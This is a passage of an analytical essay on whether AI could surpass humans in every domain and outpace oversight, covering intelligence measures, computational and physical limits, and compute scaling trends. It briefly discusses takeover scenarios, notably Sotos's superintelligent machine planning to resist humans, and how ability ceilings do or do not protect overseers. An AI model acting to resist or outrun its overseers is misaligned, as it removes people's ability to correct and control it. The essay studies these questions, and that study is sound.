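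The reason scores on different benchmarks rise together matters for the claim that AI will exceed human intelligence in every domain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Both worlds would produce much the same general factor in the scores.

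Epoch's data provide some evidence for the contingent world, though Epoch considers it weak. The second component, which was borderline statistically significant, separated models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end, which fits the company's focus on agentic coding. If the world is deep, AI should improve even in domains that nobody has targeted, but in a contingent world, a domain where training data are scarce and nobody wants to pay for progress could remain an exception for a long time.

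### Strange intelligence

All these factor analyses compare AI models with one another, and a single scale works much less well when it also includes people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) explains that most people do almost perfectly on certain abstract visual puzzles and no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the opposite. No single number can rank people above these models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions.

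The lab replaced the single number with scores on four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. The new version was much better at predicting scores the lab had held back. But the lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs produced the same four axes only after it added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything. The data show that one axis is too few, but not that four is the right number.

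People and machines can also get similar scores for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a task in which the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes unnecessarily. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so most of their difficulty was in remembering. The models always had this record, but several still scored near zero on the hardest version with pictures. In one condition, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to do worse in the same conditions as people did. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an average score would not show this kind of gap.

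Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and may mix unusual insight with mistakes few people would make even within one domain. An image classifier might identify thousands of objects correctly but confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think such an error shows a lack of intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that humans lack it. They also think a brilliant result on one kind of test is no reason to expect brilliance elsewhere.

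They also predict that people will probably keep outperforming machines at some things for as long as human and AI architectures differ. This doesn't follow from the rest of their case. Different architectures are a good reason to expect different patterns of ability, but a machine's abilities could be very uneven and still exceed people's in every domain. A calculator works nothing like a brain, for example, and people have no advantage over it in arithmetic.

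Kelly reaches a similar prediction from the engineering rule that nothing can be the best at everything. He argues that a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist, and that no single entity will outperform humans at everything they do. He points out that machines as a class beat humans at running, lifting and cutting, but after two centuries of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

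The rule applies when resources are fixed, because a designer with limited memory has to choose what to use it for. But a system with far more resources can be worse than the best specialist at each task and still be better than a human, who is also a generalist. A modern phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera, but it does the jobs of an ordinary camera, a calculator and a street atlas from 1980 better than they did. An AI system can also pass a task to a specialised program, and the two together might count as one system. Kelly's physical example is stronger, because it shows that machines can lead at many separate tasks for a very long time before anyone combines those abilities in one machine.

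### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence in a way that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and programs. They took it to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate.

- π is the agent, or more exactly its rule for choosing the next action from everything it has seen so far.
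- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A game of chess could be one, and so could a simulated stock market.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about one in a million.
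- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

The weights favor simple explanations. Legg and Hutter see the same preference in pattern tests for people, where the right answer continues the simplest pattern. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The score still puts every possible agent on one scale, with a theoretical agent called AIXI at the top. Genewein and colleagues have this scale in mind when they describe a continuum from AGI to superintelligence.

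But the length of a program depends on the machine or programming language it is written for. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the shortest chess program is one word long. For many purposes the difference hardly matters, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so complexity never changes by more than the translator's length. In the Legg-Hutter formula, however, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 10^30.

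Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect the score. A reference machine can put great weight on an environment that gives an agent zero reward forever if it departs from a chosen rule. With a suitable machine, any rule a computer can follow, even a stupid one, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and a version of AIXI designed for a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They conclude that the score, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

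The obvious reply is to use a natural machine instead of a contrived one. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes a practical test that draws random programs from a simple machine. The results were sensible and changed little when the researchers modified the machine slightly, though they tried only one basic design. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why it is hard to define "natural" more generally. A machine might count as natural if a short program can translate it into some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

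Even with an agreed machine, a higher score would not mean better performance in every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the simplest environments almost completely determine the score. A realistic hospital ward would take an enormous program to describe, so its weight in the score would be close to zero, and an incompetent nurse could outscore a good one. Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the tasks to those of present or future human interest. That would make the measure more relevant, but someone would have to decide which tasks to include and how much each counts.

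### No free lunch

Some critics of the idea of general intelligence argue that no method of solving problems is better than any other overall. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s. Roughly, these prove that any two methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, suppose a program sees two binary digits and has to guess the third. There are eight possible three-digit sequences. Each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another, so every rule for guessing is right in exactly four of the eight cases. "Repeat the last digit" does as well as "always guess 0", and on average both do only as well as flipping a coin.

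The usual reply is that real-world problems are not a random sample of all possible problems. Days follow nights, objects stay where people put them, and most sequences people want to predict have some pattern. A method that exploits those patterns will do better in practice and worse only in worlds that never occur. The theorems therefore don't rule out a machine that beats people at everything people do.

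They do rule out the most extreme version of the every-domain claim, that a machine could beat humans in every conceivable environment. So does a result that Leike and Hutter proved about all computable environments, which is that if one agent does better than another in some environment, it does worse in a different one. For any superintelligence, someone could invent a world that rewards an agent for acting exactly as a particular human would and punishes it for anything cleverer. The claim therefore has to be about domains that exist or could plausibly come to exist.

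### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about this. Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is itself highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to explore many possible sequences of moves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025) adds his remark that many animals are better than humans at some tasks.

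Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. But he argued that brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines, whose design could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought LeCun had missed how impressive it was that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all.

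Much of the disagreement is about the word "general". LeCun was describing what brains do with the memory they have, while Hassabis was describing what a similar design could learn if its memory were unlimited. Hassabis's argument has the same weakness as Deutsch's, since a brain with a human lifespan can't use unlimited time. LeCun is right that people are specialised, but they are also much more general than a chess program, and he gave no reason to deny that generality comes in degrees.

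Neither position settles whether machines will surpass people in every domain. Even if human intelligence is a collection of specialised skills, as LeCun thinks, a machine could surpass people one skill at a time.

### Winning on average and winning everywhere

The choice of weights decides many comparisons between minds. Here are two imaginary systems with scores out of 100 on three tasks.

| | System A | System B |
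|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95 | 60 |
| Persuasion | 70 | 65 |
| Nursing | 30 | 80 |
| Average with equal weights | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Average with mathematics counting for half | 72.5 | 66.3 |

B is more intelligent if the three tasks are weighted equally, but A is if mathematics counts for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each. A university and a hospital could both be right to prefer different systems, and asking which is really smarter would add nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same objection to any overall score, writing that if a system scores 3.56 on one model of intelligence, it will score very differently on some equally plausible model.

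A third system, C, scores 96 in mathematics, 75 in persuasion and 85 in nursing. It beats A by 1, 5 and 55 points, and B by 36, 10 and 5. Because C leads on every task, any weighted average ranks it first, as long as no weight is negative. This ranking depends only on which system did better at each task, so we don't need to decide how a point in mathematics compares with a point in nursing.

This is why Kelly's objection does not refute the every-domain claim. "Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a machine that does better at every task, even if it may have none for a machine that does better at some and worse at others. The same problem can arise within a domain, though. Nursing includes giving injections, noticing that a patient is getting worse and comforting a frightened family. If a machine were better at only two of these, whether it was the better nurse would again depend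 on how much weight each task was given.

The claim that AI will exceed human intelligence in every domain doesn't depend on how the domains are weighted, but a single lasting exception would refute it. A machine that beat people at 999 tasks out of 1,000 would come out ahead on almost any average, yet the claim would still be false if people kept their lead at the last task.

The likelihood of such an exception depends on whether abilities rise together. Suppose there are 1,000 domains and AI has a 99.9% chance of eventually overtaking people in each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of AI overtaking people in all 1,000 is about 37%. If one underlying ability drives performance in every domain, as in Epoch's deep world, the outcomes will tend to go the same way, and the chance could be close to 99.9%.

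## How much room there is above human ability

The argument that AI will outpace human oversight assumes that human ability is well below the highest possible. Whether that is true depends on the task. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. A task can have little headroom because people already do it almost perfectly, like adding two small numbers, or because nothing could do it well, like predicting a fair coin toss.

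### Brains and computers

The human brain evolved under tight constraints. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult's brain runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of the body's resting energy use. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary computer processor goes through about three billion steps in that time. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second, so they take a little over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in an optical fibre covers 250 kilometres in the same time, so a computer spread across a small country could send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain can.

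Computers can also use far more power than a brain. A data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses as much as ten million brains. The brain is more efficient, though. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) cites estimates that it does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 arithmetic operations per second. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 per second on 700 watts, so by these estimates the brain does 35 to 350 times as much computation per watt. The estimates are rough, because nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to do what a brain does.

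Digital systems can also do some things that brains can't. A medical school needs years to train each surgeon, but once an AI system has learned a job, its developer can copy the program and its memory exactly and run as many copies as the hardware allows. Genewein and colleagues add that the copies can pool what they learn, for example by averaging the adjustments that training makes to each of them. Their owner can pause them, restore them from a backup or move them to a better computer. Current models can already take in several books in seconds. All these advantages grow as computers improve, while brains stay much the same.

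The computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggests that communicating slowly might have helped people think. People absorb and share information much more slowly than they process it, so they need compact, abstract ideas to communicate at all. Machines that can exchange raw data have less need for such ideas and might never form them. Genewein and colleagues answer that models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, though the researchers aren't sure that this is enough.

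Thinking faster is also different from thinking better. A machine that ran a human mind a thousand times faster would get through a year's thinking in about nine hours, but waiting an hour for someone to answer an email would seem to take six weeks. Hutter argues that if machines differed from people only in speed, people could understand what the machines did by recording it and replaying it in slow motion, as long as the recording equipment could keep up. Supervisors would fall far behind such a machine, but they would still be able to understand everything it did.

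Hutter thinks AI could surpass humans in more than speed. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, and he sees no good argument that humans are near the top of the scale, though he admits they might be. People may be better at achieving their goals than they appear, since behaviour that looks irrational sometimes makes sense once an observer knows what the person wanted.

### Physical limits

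Physics limits every possible mind, but most of the limits are enormously far above the brain.

| | Human brain | Physical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to about 120 m/s | 300,000,000 m/s |
| Operations per second on 20 watts | 10^15 to 10^16 | about 7 × 10^21 |
| Operations per second in 1.4 kg of matter | 10^15 to 10^16 | about 2 × 10^50 |
| Bits stored in a space the size of a brain | perhaps 10^15 | about 10^42 |

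The limit for 20 watts comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat, so 20 watts allows at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. One arithmetic operation can erase many bits, which makes the comparison with the brain inexact. But even if each operation erased a thousand bits, the limit would be about 700 times the higher estimate for the brain. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit.

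Hans Bremermann derived the limit on how fast a given mass can compute from quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy. Matter computing at that rate would have to use all its mass as energy for the computation, so it would resemble a nuclear explosion. Jacob Bekenstein derived the storage limit, which is the most information that can fit into a region of a given size and energy. Engineers will run into problems with heat and manufacturing long before either limit matters.

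The speed of light becomes a limit much sooner. Light travels only 10 centimetres in one step of a three-gigahertz processor. A message to the other side of the world takes at least 67 thousandths of a second, during which the processor completes 200 million steps. An AI system spread over the planet therefore couldn't work as a single fast mind. Its distant parts would have to do most of their thinking separately and exchange results, as the offices of a large company do.

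These figures measure computation, and a system with a thousand times more computation isn't necessarily a thousand times better at a given task. But they do show that any physical limit on computation is far above the human brain's level.

### Waiting for the world

Wheat takes months to ripen no matter how fast a machine thinks. If scientists on a ten-year research project spend one year thinking and nine waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking would shorten the project only to nine years.

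Better thinking could do more than faster thinking if it reduced the number of experiments. A good scientist chooses experiments that settle more questions at once, runs them side by side, or replaces them with calculation. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes sometimes save months of laboratory work. But Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate some systems precisely enough, such as living organisms, economies and the weather. If a drug causes harm only after ten years, and nothing measurable changes before then, a trial has to last ten years to detect the harm.

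Building things takes time too. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately devises a perfect plan for resisting humans. If the plan needs radio transmitters every thousand feet around the world, people have time to notice and interfere. But the machine would presumably look for a plan that uses only what already exists. Sotos recognises this danger and recommends securing the most dangerous existing technologies against everyone, human or machine.

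### Missing information and chaos

If a bank chooses a random six-digit code for its safe, a superintelligence with no clues has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on the first try, the same as a human burglar. Intelligence helps only in getting more information, perhaps by listening to the lock or deceiving the manager.

In a chaotic system, even very good information soon stops being enough. Small errors grow exponentially, so two states that look the same today can be completely different later. If errors double every T days, the initial error is e and the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast is E, then the forecast lasts for

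t = T × log₂(E / e)

Suppose that the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, that the first measurement is off by 0.1°C, and that the forecast is useful until it is off by 3.2°C. The error reaches that size after five doublings, so the forecast lasts five days. With measurements a thousand times more accurate, it lasts about 15 days, and with measurements a million times more accurate, about 25. Each thousandfold improvement adds only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

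The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. Errors in small features, such as single clouds, double much faster than errors in whole storms, so measuring ever smaller features extends the forecast by less and less. Many meteorologists put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks.

Some systems become unpredictable within seconds. If every bounce in a pinball machine multiplies the error in the ball's position by five, an error the width of an atom grows to about 12 centimetres in 13 bounces. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect measurements, so no increase in intelligence would let anyone predict a long game from the first shot.

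An agent that wants a particular result can often choose a plan that doesn't depend on unpredictable events. A good pinball player doesn't need to predict the game, because she traps the ball on a flipper, aims, and keeps it away from the parts of the table where she has no control. People similarly build roofs and reservoirs that work whatever the weather.

Chaos can even make a system easier to steer, since a small push now can have a large effect later. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used small engine burns and several passes by the Moon to send an old satellite, ISEE-3, to a comet it had never been meant to visit. They could do this because the motion of a spacecraft near the Earth and Moon is sensitive to small changes but still predictable for months ahead. Causing a hurricane in Florida with a push as small as a butterfly's flap would be harder, because choosing the right push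 would require the same impossibly exact measurements that a forecaster would need.

Where such exact knowledge is impossible, steering a chaotic system requires repeated corrections. An agent that can no longer observe or adjust the system loses control of it as fast as errors grow, and other agents can counteract its influence in the meantime. Chaos therefore rules out many plans that are started once and left alone, but it doesn't rule out control by an agent that keeps observing and adjusting.

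### Perfect play

Some games have an exact limit on how well they can be played. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, few enough for a computer to check them all. Many adults already play it perfectly, so AI can't play it better than they do.

A machine might still beat beginners at noughts and crosses more often than a person does. Opening in a corner leaves the opponent only one safe reply out of eight, while opening in the centre leaves four. But a person can easily learn to open in a corner too.

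Hutter contrasts tic-tac-toe with chess. Both games can be played perfectly in theory, but a perfect chess player would have to follow every possible line to the end of the game and choose the move that guarantees the best result against the best replies. This isn't feasible because chess has more than 10^44 possible positions. Players can keep getting closer to perfect chess even if they never reach it.

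The best humans are far below that ceiling. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, and top programs are rated above 3,500. Programs mostly earn their ratings by playing one another, so the two scales are only roughly comparable, but a gap of 600 rating points means that the weaker player should win about 3% of the points in their games. The programs may now be near the ceiling, since the strongest ones usually draw against each other from the normal starting position. Chess shows that an ability can have a firm upper limit and still leave room for machines to beat every human almost every time.

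How dramatic progress towards a limit looks depends partly on the scale. Suppose a perfect chess player scores 1 and a program improves from 0.99 to 0.999, which seems a tiny gain. Hutter notes that converting each score I to 1/(1 − I) keeps all players in the same order, but the program then improves from 100 to 1,000. Neither scale measures how much the improvement matters, and in a winner-take-all competition even a tiny lead could be decisive.

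AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, extends the idea of perfect play from chess to every environment a computer could simulate. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, discards those the observations contradict, and gives shorter ones more weight, as the Legg-Hutter measure does. Then it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, taking into account everything it might learn and do afterwards.

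No computer can run AIXI, because nobody can determine in general which of the infinitely many candidate programs will ever produce another output. Computable systems can approximate AIXI more and more closely. But Genewein and colleagues say that with the straightforward methods, the computing power needed for each further gain grows very rapidly, so the theory has not provided a practical method.

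Even an ideal learner needs data. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a learner tries to predict each digit, weighing programs as AIXI does. The programs' weights initially add up to at most 1, and the correct program's weight is 2^−1000. The learner always guesses the digit with more weight behind it, so a wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The correct program is never eliminated, so the total can't fall below 2^−1000, and the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes.

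That is an impressive guarantee for a sequence that never ends, but no learner could do enormously better on all such programs. A program of that length could begin by printing more than 900 random digits, and any learner would get about half of those wrong. So there is a limit to how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence. We don't know how far below that limit people are, because nobody can calculate a person's Legg-Hutter score.

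### Proved limits and conjectured limits

Some limits follow from mathematics alone. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. If somebody had written such a checker, they could write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no perfect checker exists.

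This result applies to every AI that runs on a computer, however intelligent, but it rules out only a method that works in all cases. In 2024, for example, an online collaboration finished working out which Turing machines with five internal states and two symbols eventually stop when they start on a blank tape. A superintelligence might go much further, although no program could do the same for machines of every size.

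Other limits concern how long a calculation takes. For many problems, such as deciding whether a delivery driver can visit a list of towns within a certain distance, a proposed answer is easy to check but seems hard to find. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve every case of these problems, but nobody has proved it (this is the P versus NP problem). Even if they are right, a system might do very well in practice. Delivery companies find good routes every day without a method that quickly finds the best route on every map.

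In October 2026 AI refuted a well-known conjecture of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of making yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions. Each condition has up to three parts, at least one of which must hold, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays at home". With 100 choices, there are about 10^30 combinations. Known algorithms were faster than trying them all, but their running time still grew exponentially. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n choices, where c is some fixed number greater than zero.

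OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis with a computer-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both algorithms take about 2^(C × n × r) steps, where C is a constant and r is log log n / √(log n). Since r shrinks towards zero as n grows, no fixed c can satisfy the hypothesis.

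But r shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is still about 0.97 for a million choices, and it falls to 0.13 only at 2^10,000 choices. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how many choices a problem must have before Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best earlier ones. Even after he improved the algorithm, his estimate for general 3-SAT was 2^(8.6 billion) choices, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. He also proved that, in his model of the running time, no algorithm built on the same kind of grid could gain anything below about 2^6,000 choices. Many researchers believed in a limit that was false, but this discovery has not made any 3-SAT problem that could fit in the universe easier to solve.

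The new algorithms also don't help with some hard problems. Fortnow notes that they offer nothing new for finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many choices. Many published results relied on ETH to show that other problems are hard. They have lost that support, but their conclusions may still be true.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of those conclusions need only a small change if an older and weaker hypothesis from 1990 is true. That hypothesis, which is also unproven, rules out any algorithm that solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. For n = 1,000, such an algorithm would take about 2^933 steps instead of 2^1000, which would be no practical help.

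*3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog that also published Fortnow's post, explains why people believe such conjectures. It was written two years before the refutation but published only afterwards. One of its examples is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and according to the post, researchers widely believed when it was written that no method could be substantially faster. Their main evidence was that many people had tried to find one and failed. Those failures are reasonable evidence about what people can do, but much weaker evidence about what a greater intelligence could do.

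The history of matrix multiplication shows the difference between a limit on known methods and a limit on all methods. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had reached n^2.371. The exponent can't be below 2 because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected the lowest achievable exponent to be exactly 2.

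In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm that achieves this exponent. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) gives another proof of the bound and shows that no combination of the ingredients in that proof can do better, though it leaves open whether a completely different method could.

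On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no algorithm can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, with an exponent below 9/4. The 9/4 exponent was formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the proof works by contradiction, because a faster algorithm would let someone shrink a certain kind of network repeatedly until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows. With an exponent of 9/4, multiplying the number of rows and columns in very large matrices by 16 increases the number of operations roughly 512 times with the best possible methods, compared with 4,096 times with the usual method. A superintelligence couldn't avoid that growth, although it might find that an approximate answer was good enough or that it didn't need to multiply the matrices at all.

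Many experts believed in a barrier for 3-SAT that doesn't exist, and many expected matrix multiplication to reach an exponent of 2, which the formalized result rules out. A list of things no AI will ever do should therefore separate what has been proved impossible from what nobody has managed yet.

### What "without limit" can mean

Taken literally, "without limit" is false. No machine will determine for every program whether it stops, predict a long game of pinball from the first shot, or reliably beat a careful player at tic-tac-toe. The phrase can reasonably mean that no known limit is close to human ability. That was true of chess, but it is not true of tic-tac-toe or of detailed weather forecasts a month ahead.

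Nobody knows the upper limit of ability in many domains that matter more. For example, we don't know how much better than the best human persuader a machine could be, even though no persuader can convince someone who refuses to listen. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their own list of limits doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

So the first step of the argument against oversight is right about some domains, wrong about others and untested in many more. Where it is right, a ceiling on ability gives overseers little protection. In chess, for example, the ceiling is perfect play, but that doesn't help Carlsen against a computer. A limit helps overseers if it is close to human ability, or if it forces the machine to wait for something they can see and interrupt, such as the construction of a factory.

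## Whether more computing power keeps buying more ability

Room for ability above the human level matters only if AI keeps improving enough to reach it, and step 2 of the argument against oversight assumes that it will. The main reason to expect this is that, for more than a decade, developers have made AI better by training larger models on more data with more computing power. If AI became good enough to do AI research itself, developers would have another way to keep improving it.

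### Scaling laws

A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If it gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its error on that word is −ln(p), which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows as p shrinks. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how the average error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. A simple one is

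L = E + A × C^(−α)

- L is the average error.
- C is the computing power used in training.
- E is the irreducible error, which would remain however large C became. Nobody can be sure which word follows "My favourite colour is", so no model can predict text perfectly.
- A × C^(−α) is the reducible error. Researchers find the constants A and α by fitting the formula to many training runs.

Suppose that E is 1.6, the reducible error is 0.4 and α is 0.05. Ten times more computing power multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Halving the reducible error takes 2^20, or about a million, times more computing power, which would take six years at tenfold growth a year. The total error would fall from 2.0 to 1.8 in that time, and only to 1.7 after six more years.

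A small change in the exponent changes these numbers enormously. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a value of about 0.05, but their formula had no irreducible term. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included one in 2022, and their results imply an exponent of about 0.15. At that value, halving the reducible error takes only about a hundred times more computing power, or two years. Hoffmann's group also found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. The group's model, Chinchilla, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about the same computing power, because Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as much text.

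Scaling laws summarise past training runs, and no known theory guarantees that they will hold far outside the range researchers have tested. Genewein and colleagues say the laws have predicted improvement very well over limited ranges, but also point to cases where simple versions fail.

### Why error is a poor guide to ability

A 10% lower error from a million times more computing power may be a bigger improvement than it sounds, because the average error counts every word equally, even though some words matter far more than others.

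Suppose the solution to a mathematics problem is 1,000 words long. A model predicts 999 of them easily, but the remaining word expresses the key idea. If further training raises the model's probability of producing that word from 1% to 90%, its chance of solving the problem rises by about as much, but its average error per word falls by only 0.0045.

Long tasks magnify small improvements too. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 13% of such tasks. At 99% per step it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. Steady improvement in per-step accuracy can therefore look like a sudden new ability when researchers score only finished tasks.

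The error can also fall without any useful gain, for example if the model gets better at predicting the boilerplate at the bottom of web pages. So we can't use a scaling law to predict which abilities the next increase in computing power will bring. Genewein and colleagues think exponential growth in computing power could produce anything from steady to exponential growth in ability.

### Effective compute

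Developers can also get more out of the same chips by finding better algorithms. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by such gains in efficiency. Genewein and colleagues estimate its growth from three trends:

- The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades.
- Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade.
- Better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 a year. Their example is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, whose performance later programs matched with far less computing power.

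Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which the group rounds down to 10. It calls this conservative, since some estimates put the gain from algorithms at a factor of 6 a year, but it also warns that the true rate could be much lower. Over six years, growth of 10 times a year compounds to a factor of a million, compared with about 16,000 at 5 times a year and 64 million at 20 times.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, it would multiply by ten billion. A developer that can run one copy of an AI system today could then run more copies than there are people. Even if spending stopped growing, the DeepMind group expects the other two trends to cut the cost of running a given system at least fourfold a year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing power today would then cost less than $1,000 in ten years. That would make today's abilities very cheap to use without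 necessarily creating new ones.

### Data, money, energy and chips

Hoffmann's group found that training text should grow roughly in proportion to model size, and therefore with the square root of computing power. The computing power behind the largest training runs has risen about fourfold a year, so those runs need about twice as much text each year. At that rate, a supply 100 times larger than today's training sets would last less than seven years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade.

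Developers can use video and other media, or have models write new training material. Models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output tend to stop improving or get worse, so developers need a way to select the good material. Selection is easy in some domains. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go entirely by playing against itself, because the rules determined who had won each game. Selection is harder when a model writes its own practice conversations with frightened patients, because no rule determines which ones went well.

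Money is a harder limit over ten years than over five. If spending grows 2.5 times a year, a developer that spends $1 billion on hardware now would spend $98 billion in five years and $9.5 trillion in ten, about a third of what the United States economy produces in a year. Spending can't follow that trend for a decade unless AI brings in enormous returns. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. Growth has since slowed at Anthropic, which had been growing fastest. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company's revenue rose about 47% in the third quarter, after about 144% in the second.

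If chips' energy efficiency improved only as fast as their computing power per dollar, energy use would grow as fast as spending. The successor to a data centre that draws 200 megawatts today would then draw 20 gigawatts in five years, about the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. In ten years it would draw 1,900 gigawatts, more than half of the world's current electricity use.

Adding chips also doesn't bring a proportional gain. Genewein and colleagues explain that running a large model requires constantly moving data between memory and processors, and between thousands of chips, which can take longer than the arithmetic. New designs might help, but chip factories take years to build.

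People might also choose to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei urged the industry in September 2026 to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Hutter thought in 2012 that if anything prevented runaway progress, it would most likely be a lack of willingness, but he didn't think this very likely. Competition between companies and between countries discourages slowing down.

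These constraints make a decade of tenfold annual growth doubtful. They give much less reason to expect growth to stop in the next few years, and Genewein and colleagues think another thousandfold increase by about 2030 is credible.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

AI developers now use large amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning as well as for training models to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Developers also let models reason at length before answering, which uses more computing power for each question.

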